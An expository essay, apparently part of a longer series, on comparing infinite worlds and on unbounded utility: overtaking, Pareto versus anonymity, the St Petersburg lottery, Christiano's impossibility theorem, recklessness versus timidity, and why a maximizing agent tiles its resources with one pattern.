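Economists found ways to compare infinite histories without computing their totals. In 1928 the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey asked how much a nation should save, and refused to value enjoyment less because it comes later. He assumed enjoyment has a highest attainable level, which he called "bliss", and ranked plans by their total shortfall from it.

Suppose bliss is 10 per period. The plan ⟨5, 8, 10, 10, …⟩ falls short of bliss by 5 + 2 = 7, while ⟨2, 9, 10, 10, …⟩ falls short by 8 + 1 = 9. Both plans contain infinite enjoyment, but the first is better because its total shortfall is smaller.

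Ramsey's method doesn't depend on the order of the periods, because shortfalls are never negative and their sum is the same in any order. But it needs a bliss level and plans that approach it fast enough for the total shortfall to be finite. If bliss is above 9, the method cannot rank a plan that yields 9 in every period above one that yields 8, since both shortfalls are infinite. It also cannot be applied to an agent whose joy has no limit in any period, because that agent has no bliss level.

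The *overtaking criterion* needs no bliss level. Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, trace it and its close relatives to work by Atsumi, von Weizsäcker and Gale in the 1960s. A history *x* is better than a history *y* if there is a time *T* after which the running total of *x* always exceeds that of *y*, so that *x*₁ + … + *x*ₜ > *y*₁ + … + *y*ₜ for every *t* after *T*.

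For example, the running total of ⟨0, 0, 0, 2, 2, 2, …⟩ is at first lower than that of ⟨1, 1, 1, …⟩, equals it at 6 after six periods, and is higher from the seventh period on, so the first sequence is better. Finite differences also count, so ⟨1, 1, 1, …⟩ is better than ⟨0, 1, 1, …⟩ because its running total is always 1 higher.

The criterion does not rank two histories if the higher running total keeps switching between them. The running totals of ⟨1, 0, 2, 0, 2, …⟩ are 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, …, and those of ⟨0, 2, 0, 2, 0, …⟩ are 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, …, so each history is ahead half the time.

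Overtaking also requires an order in time, and adding up value over time can conflict with comparing it person by person. In *Infinite utility*, Cain (1995) objected that one action can produce more utility than another up to every point in time even though the other is better for each individual. For example, suppose there is a person for every positive whole number *n*. One action gives person *n* a benefit of 1 on day *n*, and the other gives that person a benefit of 2 on day 3*n*. By day 300 the first action has produced 300 units and the second only 200, and the first is ahead on every other day too. Yet every person eventually gets twice as much from the second. An agent that cares about people and not dates has good reason to choose the second action, although the overtaking criterion favors the first.

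### Expanding regions

Space has no natural starting point for counting value. The philosophers Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan therefore proposed in 1997 that we pick a place, expand a region evenly outwards from it, and compare the value inside the region in each world. One world is better than another if, wherever the region starts, the value inside it eventually stays higher in that world by more than some fixed positive amount.

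Suppose two worlds each contain an endless line of planets, with each planet worth 2 in the first world and 1 in the second. We can compare the worlds by adding up the value in a region that expands evenly outwards from one planet. When the region reaches *n* planets in each direction, it contains 2*n* + 1 planets, so the first world leads by 2*n* + 1, wherever the region starts. This method needs distances to define even expansion, and a way to match the places in one world with those in the other. People have no comparable arrangement, since we could list them by height, by age or in countless other ways.

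Some comparisons between worlds depend on where we start adding up value. Suppose the central planet on the line is worth 10, every planet to its right is worth 1, and every planet to its left is worth −1. A region that grows from the centre always contains a total of 10, so this world looks better than an empty one. If the region starts 20 planets to the left, its total settles at −30, and the world looks worse. Vallentyne and Kagan's rule therefore doesn't rank the two worlds. Ord's method of adding up value across space has the same problem, because it needs a privileged starting point and physical space probably has none.

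The rule also ranks a world higher when its happy planets are closer together. If happy planets lie two light years apart on an endless line, moving them to one light year apart doubles the number in any large region. Under the rule, this change outweighs any finite number of miserable planets added at the same time, even if nobody on the happy planets is better off. An agent that values joy but doesn't care how close together joyful beings are would not accept this.

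An agent can compare two worlds that contain infinite value by adding up how much better or worse each person's life is in one than in the other, as Rubio does. Goodman and Lederman study a version of this rule that ranks two worlds only if the order of the sum doesn't matter. If infinitely many people gain 1 and two people lose 3, the gains outweigh the losses in any order. If infinitely many people gain 1 and infinitely many others lose 1, the result depends on the order, so the rule leaves the worlds unranked.

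### Pareto against anonymity

Two principles explain much of this trouble. The *Pareto principle*, as Askell (2018) states it in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, is that if two worlds contain the same people, and some are better off in the first while nobody is worse off, the first world is better. *Anonymity* is the principle that swapping who gets what makes a world neither better nor worse. When the population is finite, ranking worlds by total value satisfies both principles.

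For an infinite population the principles contradict each other. Vallentyne (2001), in *Infinity in ethics*, describes a pair of sequences that we can read as the lives of the same people, in the same order, in two worlds:

- World A: 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …
- World B: 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …

The first person is better off in B and everyone else is equally well off, so B is better by Pareto. But B is only a rearrangement of A, in which every 0 moves two places to the right, the first 1 moves one place to the left, and every other 1 moves two places to the left. By anonymity, A and B are therefore equally good.

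Ramsey's method avoids this conflict because it compares only worlds with a finite total shortfall. Rearranging such a world doesn't change its shortfall, and improving somebody's life reduces it. In worlds A and B, infinitely many people fall short of the higher level, so the total shortfall is infinite and the method can't compare them.

Economists have mostly kept Pareto and weakened anonymity. *Finite anonymity* requires indifference only when finitely many people trade places. Overtaking satisfies it, since the two worlds' running totals are equal again after the last trade. But finite anonymity still lets the order of the generations matter, and Goodman and Lederman doubt that it captures everything Ramsey meant by impartiality.

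They prefer a principle called *permutation invariance*. If we rearrange the people in two worlds in the same way, the ranking of those two worlds should stay the same. This is consistent with Pareto, but Askell showed that no complete ranking satisfies both. Goodman and Lederman give a short proof:

1. Take two separate infinite groups of people, the Reds and the Blues. In world R only the Reds are happy, and in world B only the Blues are. Everyone who isn't happy has a life worth 0.
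2. Swapping the Reds with the Blues turns each world into the other. If R were better than B, then B would also have to be better than R, which is impossible. The same goes for B being better than R.
3. Suppose instead that they are equally good, and make one Red in R unhappy. By Pareto the new world is worse than R, so it is also worse than B.
4. The remaining happy Reds are still infinite in number, so we can pair them with the Blues and swap the two groups. That swap turns the new world into B and B into the new world, so the new world would also have to be better than B, which is again impossible.

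R is therefore neither better nor worse than B, nor equally good. Goodman and Lederman prove a limit on how far another rule could fill such gaps. For worlds in which lives take only finitely many different values, their rule of summing differences makes every comparison that any ranking can make while satisfying Pareto, permutation invariance and one further condition. This condition is that blending two worlds with the same third world, person by person and in the same proportions, never reverses their order. An agent that rejects it, perhaps because the agent cares about equality, could have a different ranking, though not a complete one.

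### Complete rankings that nobody can write down

An agent that settles for finite anonymity can have a complete ranking, at least in theory. In 1980, the economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved that complete and transitive rankings of infinite histories can satisfy both Pareto and finite anonymity. *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams* (Greinecker and Nielsen, 2025) describes his result and a series of others about how badly behaved these rankings must be.

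Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that no such ranking can be continuous if histories count as similar when they are close in every period at once. The theorem about compact sets therefore does not apply here.

Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra showed in 2003 that no utility function can represent such a ranking, if utilities are ordinary real numbers. A counting argument explains why, even when each period is simply good (1) or bad (0):

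1. List all the fractions between 0 and 1, and match the first with period 1, the second with period 2, and so on.
2. For each real number *p* between 0 and 1, let world A(*p*) be good in exactly those periods whose fraction is below *p*. Let B(*p*) be the same world with one more good period. By Pareto, B(*p*) is better, so there must be a gap between the utilities of A(*p*) and B(*p*).
3. If *q* is larger than *p*, A(*q*) has infinitely many more good periods than A(*p*). It is therefore better than B(*p*). If necessary, we can first swap two periods of B(*p*) so that its additional good period is also good in A(*q*), and then apply Pareto. So the whole gap for *q* lies above the gap for *p*.
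4. Every gap contains a fraction, and no two gaps overlap. There would have to be at least as many fractions as real numbers between 0 and 1, but Cantor proved that there are more real numbers.

An agent with such a ranking can still look for a best world, though not for a near-optimal one.

Complete rankings of this kind may exist, but nobody can describe one explicitly enough to use it. William Zame (2007) and Luc Lauwers (2010) showed that any proof that they exist must rely heavily on the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians assume that they can pick one member from each of infinitely many sets, even when they have no rule for picking. Lauwers showed that such a ranking would yield a *non-Ramsey set*. *Social welfare relations and irregular sets* (2020) defines this as a collection of infinite sets of whole numbers such that every infinite set of whole numbers has some infinite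 subsets in the collection and others outside it.

Greinecker and Nielsen disprove Zame's further claim that a strict ranking which treats periods fairly must leave almost all pairs of histories undecided. They slightly change Svensson's argument to obtain a complete ranking that treats two histories as equal only if one is a finite rearrangement of the other. If coin tosses decide which periods are good in each of two histories, the chance of a tie is zero. Zame's other theorems still hold, so rankings can be decisive but impossible to write down.

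Dropping Pareto and finite anonymity does not necessarily help. Under *strong equity*, a history gets better whenever the gap between a better-off and a worse-off generation narrows and nothing else changes. *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders satisfying consequentialist equity* (2026) proves that if a numerical ranking with this property exists, so does a non-Ramsey set, even with only eight possible levels of utility.

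### An infinite value that nothing exceeds

Unless lives have a maximum value, rules that respect Pareto again lead to an endless series of better worlds, because any infinite world is worse than one where each life is worth 1 more. Ord assigns such worlds values from the *hyperreal numbers*, which extend the real numbers to include infinite and infinitely small ones. He represents a history by its sequence of running totals and writes ω for the sequence 1, 2, 3, and so on. Then ⟨1, 1, 1, …⟩ is worth ω, ⟨2, 2, 2, …⟩ is worth 2ω, and ⟨0, 1, 1, …⟩ is worth ω − 1. There is always a larger hyperreal number, so this scale has no maximum.

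If there is a single infinite value, ∞, and nothing exceeds it, then any world with that value is optimal, because it is at least as good as every other world. But all such worlds tie, however different they are. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1979 that a civilization with finite energy could think forever by hibernating for longer and longer between periods of activity. With a single infinite value, this almost entirely dormant future is as good as one in which everyone flourishes all the time. Under Ord's method, Dyson's future has a value of around the logarithm of ω, which is infinite but far smaller than ω. An agent that prefers constant flourishing has to rank one of these futures above the other, so it can't treat every infinite world as best.

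But an infinite utility can be maximal for a better reason. In *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization*, Lehmann distinguishes infinite utilities from unbounded ones. He imagines a patient who will die within weeks without surgery. The surgery will lead either to a long and happy life or to immediate death. If the patient regards a long and happy life as infinitely better than the alternatives, any chance of success above zero makes surgery the better choice. This preference violates continuity, but Lehmann does not think it is irrational.

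The economist Robert Aumann argued that utilities should be bounded. If they were unbounded, then for any chance of winning, however small, some prize would be so good that a patient should give up a guaranteed long and happy life to gamble on it, even though losing meant death. Lehmann replies that this objection does not apply to infinite utilities as such. A long and happy life can have infinite utility and also be the best possible outcome, so no prize would be worth risking it for.

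In Lehmann's example the patient's preferences supply the top, and the infinite number only records how far below it everything else lies. An agent that would rather have two long and happy lives than one has no such top. Even Lehmann's way of comparing utilities, which ignores differences that are negligible in proportion to the whole, treats ω + 1 and ω as equal but puts 2ω above both. Making a value infinite does not by itself stop an agent from wanting more. (Another approach, the Saturation View, gives infinite worlds finite values.)

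### Infinite joy alongside infinite suffering

Conflicting values add a further problem. Suppose an agent wants joy and wants to avoid suffering, and a world contains infinite amounts of both. Subtracting infinite suffering from infinite joy gives no definite answer, so the agent may be unable to tell whether this world is better than an empty one. Summing differences person by person leaves the two worlds unranked. Comparing totals within expanding regions may rank them, but the result can depend on where the joy and suffering are, even if moving them would change nobody's life.

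Ord compares a universe in which 99% of the people on each planet are happy and 1% are miserable with one in which the proportions are reversed. Each universe has infinitely many happy people and infinitely many miserable people, so the happy people in one can be paired with the happy people in the other, and likewise the miserable. Ord still thinks the mostly happy universe is infinitely better, and comparing the universes by expanding regions gives the same verdict. Comparing them person by person gives a result that depends on who is happy in each. Suppose each planet has 100 people, who exist in both universes. If the one person on each planet who is happy in the mostly miserable universe is also happy in the mostly happy one, the mostly happy universe is better by Pareto. If that person is instead miserable in the mostly happy universe, then 99 people on each planet are better off there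 and one is worse off. Infinitely many people are then better off in each universe than in the other, so summing the differences gives no verdict. It seems hard to believe that which person is miserable could decide whether the mostly happy universe is better.

Using hyperreal values does not always resolve such cases either. Suppose joy and suffering alternate and keep growing, as in 1, −2, 3, −4, …. The running total is then 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, …. To turn this sequence into a single hyperreal number, Ord needs an *ultrafilter*, which determines, for every set of positions in the sequence, whether that set or the remaining positions count. The world is worth ω/2 + 1/2 if the odd positions count and −ω/2 if the even positions count, but nothing about the joy or the suffering favours either choice.

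Some comparisons do not depend on which ultrafilter we use. For example, adding 7 to any one term always makes the world better by exactly 7. So even if an agent cannot say whether a world of infinite joy and infinite suffering is better than nothing, it can be sure that relieving one person's pain, with everything else unchanged, would make the world better.

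## Unbounded value under uncertainty

Expected utility can be infinite even if every possible world is finite. This can happen when an agent's utility has no upper limit and the agent is unsure which world it will get.

An agent might ignore uncertainty when asking which world is best, because it can compare worlds as though it could have any of them for certain. Measuring how much better one world is than another, however, usually depends on the agent's preferences between lotteries. Suppose it is indifferent between a world with 30 units of joy for certain and a lottery with equal chances of an empty world and a world with 30 units of joy and 20 of discovery. Adding 20 units of discovery to the world with joy is then worth as much as adding 30 units of joy to the empty world. If the agent's preferences between lotteries contradict each other, this comparison has no meaning.

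Some believe there are facts about how much better one outcome is than another that don't depend on lotteries, a view Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. Others, such as the philosopher John Broome, think the question of how much better is at best ambiguous until choices under risk give it a meaning.

### The St Petersburg lottery

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, Nicolaus Bernoulli introduced the problem in 1713. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss *n*, the prize is 2ⁿ dollars or, in this version, a world with 2ⁿ units of joy.

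| First heads on toss | Chance | Units of joy | Chance × joy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 | 1 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1,024 | 1 |
| *n* | 1/2ⁿ | 2ⁿ | 1 |

If an agent's utility is the number of units of joy, *J*, each row adds 1 to its expected utility. There is no last row, so the total is infinite. Yet the agent has a 1 in 2 chance of getting only 2 units, and a 1 in 512 chance of getting more than 1,000.

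In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) reach a similar conclusion without relying on the infinite sum. They consider a shortened lottery that pays nothing if the first *n* tosses are all tails. It has finitely many outcomes and an expected value of *n*. The full lottery never pays less than the shortened one and sometimes pays more, so it is worth more than *n* units. Since this holds for every *n*, the agent prefers the full lottery to any finite amount of joy. Every prize is finite, so the agent prefers the lottery to every world that could result from it, and would trade any winnings for another ticket.

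An infinitely good world, meaning one better than any finite amount of joy, is better than every prize in the lottery, so having it for certain is better than having the lottery. The lottery is therefore better than every finite amount of joy and worse than anything that exceeds them all. No possible outcome falls between the two, so none is worth the same as the lottery. Russell and Isaacs point out that exotic numbers such as the hyperreals cannot fill this gap, because the same argument applies to any number we might assign to the lottery.

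Diminishing returns solve the original problem but not the general one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 response, which was to use expected utility instead of expected dollars, since each additional dollar is worth less to someone who already has many. If an agent's utility is the square root of joy, the lottery in the table is worth only about 5.8 units of joy. But prizes of 4, 16, 64 and so on give this agent utilities of 2, 4, 8 and so on, which makes the expected utility infinite. The same problem arises for any unbounded utility function, because one can choose prizes that grow fast enough.

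### Two tickets, each better than the other

Preferring a lottery to each of its prizes is strange but not obviously a mistake. Russell and Isaacs argue that it leads to worse trouble. Their character Lin values every dollar equally and owns a St Petersburg ticket, A. A stranger offers Lin $100 plus ticket B, which depends on a different coin, in exchange for A. The trip to meet the stranger costs only $50, so Lin sets off.

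When she arrives, she learns that ticket B has won $16. The swap would now give her $116, but ticket A is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she goes home. She would have done the same whatever B had won. She still has ticket A but has lost $50, so she would certainly have done better by staying at home.

Lin can lose money even if she predicts her own behaviour. In a second version, the stranger is coming to tell her what ticket A has won, and she can then pay $100 to swap it for ticket B. She knows that she will swap whatever A has won, but before she learns the result, swapping looks like a waste of $100. She therefore pays $50 to avoid the meeting, and so to avoid learning what A has won, although she could have gone and kept ticket A for nothing.

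Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the *Countable Sure Thing Principle*. On this principle, if one option is better than another given every answer to some question, it is better overall, even if the question has infinitely many answers. Lin prefers ticket A given any result for B, and prefers ticket B given any result for A, so the principle would make each ticket better than the other.

Most decision theorists accept this principle for questions with finitely many possible answers. A major reason is that people who violate it will sometimes pay to avoid information or choose a plan that is certain to turn out worse than another. Russell and Isaacs think this reason is about as strong when there are infinitely many possible answers. They note that such questions are ordinary, since you have no finite list of everything you might see when you look out of the window.

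### Christiano's theorem

The contradiction does not depend on assigning utilities at all. In *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Paul Christiano shows that preferences between lotteries cannot meet three conditions:

- *Antisymmetry*: two lotteries are never each better than the other.
- *Unbounded utilities*: there is an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the one before. This means that an even chance of the later outcome or a fixed baseline is better than the earlier outcome for certain.
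- *Dominance*: if we replace every part of a lottery with something better and keep the chances of the parts the same, the lottery gets better. This applies even if there are infinitely many parts.

He does not assume that the agent can compare every pair of lotteries or that its preferences are transitive.

To see how the proof works, take worlds with 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on units of joy, with 0 as the baseline. An agent with utility *J* prefers an even chance of 0 or 3 units to 1 unit for certain, and an even chance of 0 or 7 units to 3 units for certain. Now consider a lottery that gives a 1/2 chance of 0 units, a 1/4 chance of 1 unit, a 1/8 chance of 3 units, and so on. We replace each of its prizes with something better:

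| Chance | Original prize | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | Even chance of 0 or 1 |
| 1/4 | 1 | Even chance of 0 or 3 |
| 1/8 | 3 | Even chance of 0 or 7 |
| 1/16 | 7 | Even chance of 0 or 15 |

1. Every replacement is better than the original prize, so by dominance the new lottery is better than the old one.
2. In the new lottery, the chance of getting 0 units is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 and so on, which comes to 1/2. The chance of 1 unit is half of 1/2, or 1/4, and the chance of 3 units is half of 1/4, or 1/8.
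3. These are the chances in the old lottery. The two lotteries are the same, so the lottery is better than itself, which antisymmetry rules out.

If there is also no limit to how bad worlds can be, a contradiction follows from an even weaker principle than dominance: if every part of a lottery is better than some fixed outcome, the whole lottery is better than that outcome, and likewise for worse. Suppose a lottery gives a 1/2 chance of 1 unit of joy, a 1/4 chance of 3 units of suffering, a 1/8 chance of 7 units of joy, a 1/16 chance of 15 units of suffering, and so on, and that joy and suffering count equally. If we pair the first prize with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, each pair is worse than nothing on average. The first pair, for example, contributes 1/2 − 3/4 = −1/4. But if we leave the first prize alone and pair the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth,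 and so on, every part is better than nothing. The principle therefore implies that the same lottery is both better and worse than nothing. The total value of an infinite world of joy and suffering also depended on the order of counting, but here every possible world is finite.

Christiano thinks the easiest solution is to reject unbounded utilities, though he recognizes that people may simply have them. Someone who drops dominance instead may treat all infinitely good lotteries as incomparable, and then has no reason to prefer doubling the chance of every good world. For those committed to unbounded utilities, he proposes to stop using probabilities to describe uncertainty, which seems a lot to give up. He later became more sympathetic to dropping dominance.

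Russell and Isaacs assume that preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy the ordinary independence condition. They show that such preferences also satisfy their infinite version of independence if and only if there is no endless series of lotteries, each at least twice as good as the one before relative to some baseline. This is weaker than requiring utility to have an upper bound. Someone who regards a trip to the aquarium as infinitely better than a trip to the park can still meet the condition, always choosing the higher chance of the aquarium and using the park only to break ties. But the condition rules out an endless series of outcomes, each infinitely better than the one before.

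### McGee's sure loss

The philosopher Vann McGee had argued in 1999 that agents with unbounded utility are open to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss although the agent finds each one favourable. Bets on a single series of coin tosses show how this can happen to an agent with utility *J*:

| Bet | Loss | Gain | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 if first heads is on toss 1 | 3 if on toss 2 | 1/4 |
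| 2 | 4 if on toss 2 | 9 if on toss 3 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 10 if on toss 3 | 21 if on toss 4 | 1/16 |

The series continues in the same way. An agent that accepts every bet loses 1 unit if the first heads comes on toss 1, wins 3 and loses 4 if it comes on toss 2, and wins 9 and loses 10 if it comes on toss 3. The agent is certain to lose 1 unit overall, because the chance that heads never comes up is zero.

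This is much like Eve's problem with the apple. The agent always does better, in expectation, to accept one more bet, but accepting all of them is worse than accepting none. Russell and Isaacs agree that choosing a plan worse than another isn't especially blameworthy when every available plan has that defect, and they count McGee's puzzle as such a case. Lin has less of an excuse, since she could have stayed at home and no plan was certain to do better than that. One could also reply to McGee that nobody faces infinitely many bets. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* answers that it would be surprising if rationality depended on having finitely many choices to make.

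McGee nevertheless found it unreasonable to demand that utility be bounded. He argued that if it were, we should give up a thousand years of utter happiness for a Snickers bar today, provided the happiness started far enough in the future. His argument assumes that the bar adds the same utility however happy the future is, but Russell and Isaacs also quote an example from Arntzenius and colleagues that doesn't need this assumption. Methuselah would give up a guaranteed dollar for any nonzero chance of living longer, provided the extension was long enough. Russell and Isaacs think his preferences seem fine, although they lead to the same trouble that Lin is in. They are not sure what to conclude.

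### Reckless or timid

Banning lotteries with infinitely many outcomes would stop Lin's trades and Christiano's proof, but not a paradox from Beckstead and Thomas in which every lottery has only two outcomes. They imagine that you are about to die and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to replace it with a ticket for 10 years that works with a probability of 0.999. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and keeps making offers that multiply the years by 10 and cut the probability by 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working. Each trade looks good, but after all of them you will almost certainly die now, when you could have kept the guaranteed year.

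Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how to value lotteries must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- *Recklessness*: for any finite payoff and any chance above zero, there is a finite payoff so large that having that chance of it is better than having the first payoff for certain.
- *Timidity*: some slight decreases in the chance of a payoff outweigh any finite increase in its size, or at least balance it, however small a decrease must be to count as slight.
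- *Non-transitivity*: "better than" is not transitive for lotteries.

The proof follows the devil's method. If a theory isn't timid, a large enough increase in the payoff always makes up for a slight decrease in the chance of getting it. Repeating this trade finitely many times can reduce the chance from certainty to any level above zero. If betterness is also transitive, the last lottery is better than the original sure thing, so the theory is reckless.

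An agent that maximizes expected value is reckless exactly when the value it assigns to outcomes is unbounded. For example, an agent with utility *J* would give up a world with 30 units of joy for a one-in-a-billion chance of a world with 31 billion units and an otherwise certain outcome of nothing. Many philosophers call such preferences *fanatical*. In *On two arguments for fanaticism*, Russell also applies the term to the view that, for every bad outcome, a tiny chance of some extreme disaster is worse.

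Timidity is no easier to accept. Suppose a raffle gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. We change the prize so that 99% of wins save 10,000 lives and the other 1% save 999. This seems much better, and so does each further change that multiplies the larger number by ten and reduces the smaller number by one. After 1,000 changes, 99% of wins save 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and the rest save nobody. Despite these apparent improvements, a theory that is timid about cases like this implies that the final raffle is no better than the first, because the chance of saving anyone has fallen from 10% to 9.9%.

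Timid theories also make choices depend on what happens in places the agent cannot affect. Suppose an agent can choose between a tiny chance of creating some good lives and a chance a trillion times greater of creating a trillion times as many. The second option seems obviously better. Beckstead and Thomas show that a timid theory about the number of good lives sometimes implies that it is not better, because of lives that might exist in another galaxy whatever the agent does.

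A simpler way to avoid recklessness is to ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold. But if a lifespan could be any length between zero and one year, with no length more likely than another, every exact length has a probability of zero, so this rule ignores them all. Beckstead and Thomas fix this by almost ignoring the most extreme outcomes at each end of the range, but the revised theory is still timid.

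Beckstead and Thomas argue that recklessness also conflicts with plausible dominance principles and leads agents to prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however tiny, to any guaranteed finite one. An agent who is unsure which theory of value is correct, and who handles this uncertainty by maximizing expected utility, becomes reckless by giving any credence at all to a reckless theory. Beckstead and Thomas find both recklessness and timidity implausible for many kinds of goods, but they are not inclined to give up transitivity either.

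### Keeping utility unbounded

Defenders of unbounded utility can restrict the lotteries or weaken the principles for comparing them. The simplest restriction is to consider only lotteries with finitely many outcomes. This keeps expected utility finite and excludes the lottery in Christiano's proof. Christiano objects that a person might face infinitely many possible decisions in life, even if each has finitely many outcomes. That person's parents would then have faced infinitely many outcomes when they decided how to raise the child.

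A milder restriction allows infinitely many outcomes if the best and worst are unlikely enough. For example, if the chance of 2ⁿ units of joy is 3/4ⁿ, the expected amount is 3 units. One commenter on Christiano's post prefers this approach because mixing finitely many such lotteries produces another of the same kind. But an agent's actual beliefs may not fit the restriction. Christiano replies that, at least for quantities such as the number of happy people, his own uncertainty about the universe seems to have an infinite expectation, like the St Petersburg lottery. Even a one-in-a-million chance of facing that lottery makes expected utility infinite. If that chance is the same whatever the agent does, and nothing else contributes an infinitely negative expectation, every option has the same infinite expected utility.

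An agent can still distinguish between such options by comparing them in each possible situation. The philosopher Mark Colyvan's *relative expected utility* averages the difference between two options across these situations, much as Rubio's rule for infinite worlds sums the differences between lives. If one lottery always yields 1 unit more than another on the same coin tosses, it is better by 1, even though both expectations are infinite. *How to co-exist with nonexistent expectations* amends a version of this theory so that it extends ordinary expected utility theory without contradicting it. However, Colyvan's basic rule cannot rank Lin's tickets, because they depend on different coins and the average difference between them is undefined.

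Another commenter would replace Christiano's dominance condition with *stochastic dominance*. By this standard, one lottery is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some level. The two lotteries in Christiano's proof give the same chance of each outcome, so stochastic dominance ranks neither above the other. This replacement avoids the contradiction by dropping the inference from better parts to a better whole. That inference is hard to give up, but someone who thinks there is no limit to how good a world can be may be less sure of it than of their values.

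*Utility need not be bounded* takes a similar approach, revising the statistician Leonard Savage's axioms to allow unbounded utility. The revised axioms admit the St Petersburg lottery only as a "second-class" option, much as mathematicians work with functions with infinite integrals without treating them like ordinary functions.

Zachary Goodsell has developed the most sustained recent defence of unbounded utility. *Decision theory unbound* (2024) reassesses the basic principles that connect probability and value, aiming to show that unbounded utility in ethics is compatible with a desirable decision theory. *Symmetries of Value* (2025) investigates principles that could rank lotteries even where expected utility is undefined. Under these principles, adding the same amount to every prize, or multiplying every prize by the same positive number, leaves the ranking of lotteries unchanged, and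 reversing good and bad reverses the ranking.

These principles settle some cases that expected utility cannot. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent gets the St Petersburg prize as joy or as an equal amount of suffering. The expected utility is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. But swapping good and bad changes neither this lottery nor an outcome worth zero. If the lottery were better than that outcome, it would also have to be worse, and vice versa. So it is neither, and an agent that can compare all lotteries must value the two equally.

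### Worlds the agent can have for certain

All these contradictions and dilemmas arise from comparing lotteries, not from comparing worlds that the agent could have for certain. An agent that ranks worlds by their joy can therefore keep its whole ranking even if it gives up every preference between lotteries. It could also switch to the bounded utility function *J*/(*J* + 30), which ranks worlds in the same order. That would remove Christiano's contradiction but make the agent timid, and there would still be no best world if matter is unlimited.

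The agent's exchange rates are more vulnerable to incoherent preferences between lotteries. The agent can be indifferent between a world with 30 units of joy and a world with 20 units of discovery without considering lotteries. But if its preferences between lotteries are incoherent and it has no other measure of value, it can no longer say that one of these worlds is half as good as some other world.

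## Why maximizing can fill the universe with one pattern

An agent with finite matter and a finite history normally has a best world, but that world may be extremely repetitive. On many views about value, the agent should find the arrangement of matter that gives the most value per unit of resources and copy it until the resources run out. *Tiling* means filling all the available space and matter with copies of one pattern.

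### From separable value to identical copies

Four assumptions are enough to derive tiling:

- *Separability*: the value of a world is the sum of what each region contributes, whatever the other regions contain.
- *Uniformity*: a pattern is worth the same wherever it is.
- *Finite resources*: the agent has only so much matter, space, time or energy.
- *Constant returns*: the thousandth copy of a pattern costs as much as the first.

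Suppose the agent has *R* units of some resource, such as matter. A pattern's yield is its value divided by the number of units it uses. Let *e* be the highest yield of any possible pattern.

1. By separability and uniformity, a world is worth the sum of the values of the patterns in it, wherever they are.
2. No pattern yields more than *e*, so a pattern that uses *r* units is worth at most *e* × *r*.
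3. All the patterns together use at most *R* units, so no world is worth more than *e* × *R*.
4. If every unit goes into copies of a pattern with yield *e*, the world is worth exactly *e* × *R*. Putting any unit into a pattern with a lower yield makes the total smaller.

If two patterns tie for the highest yield, any mixture of them is equally good. Some matter may also be left over. If the best pattern uses 7 units of matter and the agent has 100, 14 copies leave 2 units for something smaller. If designs can get ever closer to some yield without reaching it, there is no best pattern and therefore no best world.

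A small difference in yield is enough to exclude a pattern completely. If one design gives 3 units of joy per unit of matter and another gives 2.99, the agent never makes the second, even though filling the universe with it would lose only a third of one percent of the joy.

A maximizer would still try different patterns at first, because it has to find a good one. *Value is Fragile*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that most possible maximizers would explore only as much as is efficient, and would spend most of their time using the best option they had found. Suppose an agent can use 1 unit of matter for research that raises the joy produced by each remaining unit from 3 to 3.1. With 100 units left, the research raises total joy from 300 to 306.9. With 10 units left, it lowers the total from 30 to 27.9. So research may make the early history of such a universe varied,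 but the variety ends when looking for a better pattern no longer increases total joy.

Rankings of populations can also be separable. *The Saturation View* (Forethought, 2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, calls a ranking separable if adding the same separate group of people to two populations never changes which is better. MacAskill cites a theorem by Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson showing that, given some standard technical assumptions, such a ranking must subtract a fixed *critical level*, which may be zero, from each life's welfare and add up the results.

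The critical level can change which kind of life the agent copies, but the agent still copies only one kind. Suppose a life with a welfare of 10 uses 4 units of matter and a life with a welfare of 3 uses 1 unit. With 100 units, the agent can create 25 of the first kind or 100 of the second. If the critical level is zero, the second kind gives the higher total, 300 to 250. If it is 1, that amount is subtracted from each life's welfare, and the first kind gives the higher total, 225 to 200.

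### Joy and discovery with 100 units of matter

Suppose again that each unit of matter yields 3 units of joy or 2 units of discovery, and that the agent has 100 units. The best allocation depends on whether the agent adds up the two goods themselves or their square roots:

| Matter for joy | Matter for discovery | Joy | Discovery | Joy + discovery | √joy + √discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 300 | 0 | 300 | 17.3 |
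| 99 | 1 | 297 | 2 | 299 | 18.6 |
| 60 | 40 | 180 | 80 | 260 | 22.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 150 | 100 | 250 | 22.2 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 14.1 |

An agent that maximizes joy + discovery puts all its matter into joy, because the same amount of matter always produces more joy than discovery. It produces no discovery, even though it values a unit of discovery as much as a unit of joy.

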